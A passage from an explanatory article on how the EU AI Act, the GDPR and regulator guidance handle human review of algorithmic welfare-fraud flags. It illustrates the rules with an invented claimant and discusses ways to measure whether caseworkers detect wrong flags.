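| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

An authority may have until August 2030 to comply if its system is in service before the high-risk duties begin and the system's design does not change significantly. Lawmakers gave delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

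### One flag under these rules

Nora Lind, the invented housing benefit claimant, has a score of 93, and her payments stop if a caseworker accepts the flag. The software that scored her would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, which lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The table gives a reasonable reading of what the office would have to provide once the Act's duties apply.

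| Requirement | What Nora's caseworker would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | A notice that nearly four in five people with records like Nora's have done nothing wrong, and a list of known data faults |
| Interpret the output | An explanation that 93 is a ranking, not a 93% chance of fraud |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training that includes old cases with wrong flags |
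| Disregard the output | A practical way to clear Nora without fear of punishment |
| Competence and authority | Knowledge of benefit rules, access to her full file and enough time to contact her |

The GDPR already requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they handle personal data lawfully, so the office has a reason to keep good records. If the office claims a person made the decision, it needs evidence of a real review. A log entry that reads "approved" would be weak evidence. A better record would show which documents the caseworker opened, what supported the decision apart from the flag, and whether Nora had a chance to respond.

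The AI Act also requires documentation of human oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises organisations to record and analyse overrides. The office should record its reasons for accepting flags too. If caseworkers have to write a paragraph to clear Nora but can stop her payments with one click, they will have an incentive to accept the flag.

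If the records show that caseworkers approve almost every flag within seconds, Nora could argue that the software made the decision. If a court agreed, the office would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, most likely a law that authorises the practice with safeguards. It would also have to give Nora meaningful information about how the software reached its result.

Nora might also object under the AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned software that predicts, based solely on profiling, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. In her case, the flag came before any human assessment. Whether the ban covers benefit fraud models is uncertain, partly because an office may treat fraud as an administrative matter rather than a crime.

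### Can people do what the rules ask?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. He argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and software companies shift blame to junior staff.

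The first claim is too broad for the evidence on risk scores. Screeners in Allegheny County had phone calls and correct records to work from. They investigated many families whose scores were too low, whether or not they noticed the errors. Michigan's staff may have seen only a misleading wage figure. If a law required both groups to review scores, the Allegheny screeners could do it, but Michigan's staff perhaps could not.

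Green's second claim is harder to dismiss. For example, Sweden's welfare agency defended its profiling by saying, without proof, that people it wrongly flagged would still get their benefits.

Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that it improves decisions and that the planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Nora's city would therefore have to test its caseworkers before launch.

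The most realistic evidence comes from trials in working offices, such as the one in Larimer County, though even that trial's main results were uncertain. A strict rule against using an algorithm before evidence supports its use would prevent such trials. Allowing limited, randomised pilots would solve much of this problem.

A common reply to Green is that human review can work under the right conditions. The EDPS adopts four from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, real freedom to override it and intentions that fit the role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, failed the last condition. Staff could in theory reject a wrong notice, but performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued. The recruiters and bankers who put their company's interests above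 fairness had a similar conflict.

The EDPS agrees with part of Green's critique. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that human oversight is no substitute for a sound system, and that organisations should not launch software that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm. The remaining disagreement is largely over who must prove what, and when. Green wants proof that review works before an agency adopts the tool. The AI Act requires effective oversight, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight is still difficult to define or test for.

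### Guidance on measuring error detection

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance applies to all sectors and says reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. That would help with Nora's flag, since a phone call might explain a missing bank statement.

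Under an earlier draft, reviewers were expected both to have and to use the authority to overrule the algorithm, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). Overrides can show that this authority is real, but a regulator that only counted them would reward staff for rejecting correct scores and could penalise an office whose software was rarely wrong. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, some who responded to the draft thought meaningful intervention was impossible when an algorithm relied on data and processes that nobody could understand.

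The EDPS checklist comes closest to the measurements that researchers use. It suggests tracking the error detection rate as well as the number of overrides, and regularly inserting false results to see whether staff notice. It also suggests testing how staff decide without the software, which would provide a baseline. The checklist also includes workload limits and independent review by more than one person for high-stakes decisions.

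The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it does not formally test legal compliance. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar approach in *Human review*. It expects organisations to log reviewers' decisions and suggests testing the process on a sample, but it calls giving reviewers deliberately misleading information only an "option to consider". Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention an error detection rate either, although future technical standards could include one.

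A welfare office could measure how often caseworkers catch wrong flags without putting current claimants at risk. It could take 100 closed files of flagged people whom investigators cleared, remove the outcomes, and give the files to caseworkers with the original flags. If the caseworkers accept 60 of these wrong flags, their error detection rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The office would also need to mix in some correct flags so that caseworkers could not score well by rejecting every flag. A second group of caseworkers could judge the same files without flags to provide a baseline.

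Such a test could still make the caseworkers look better than they are. The 100 wrong flags in it are all ones where an investigator found enough evidence to clear the person. Errors that nobody has caught can't be in the test, and they may be harder to spot.
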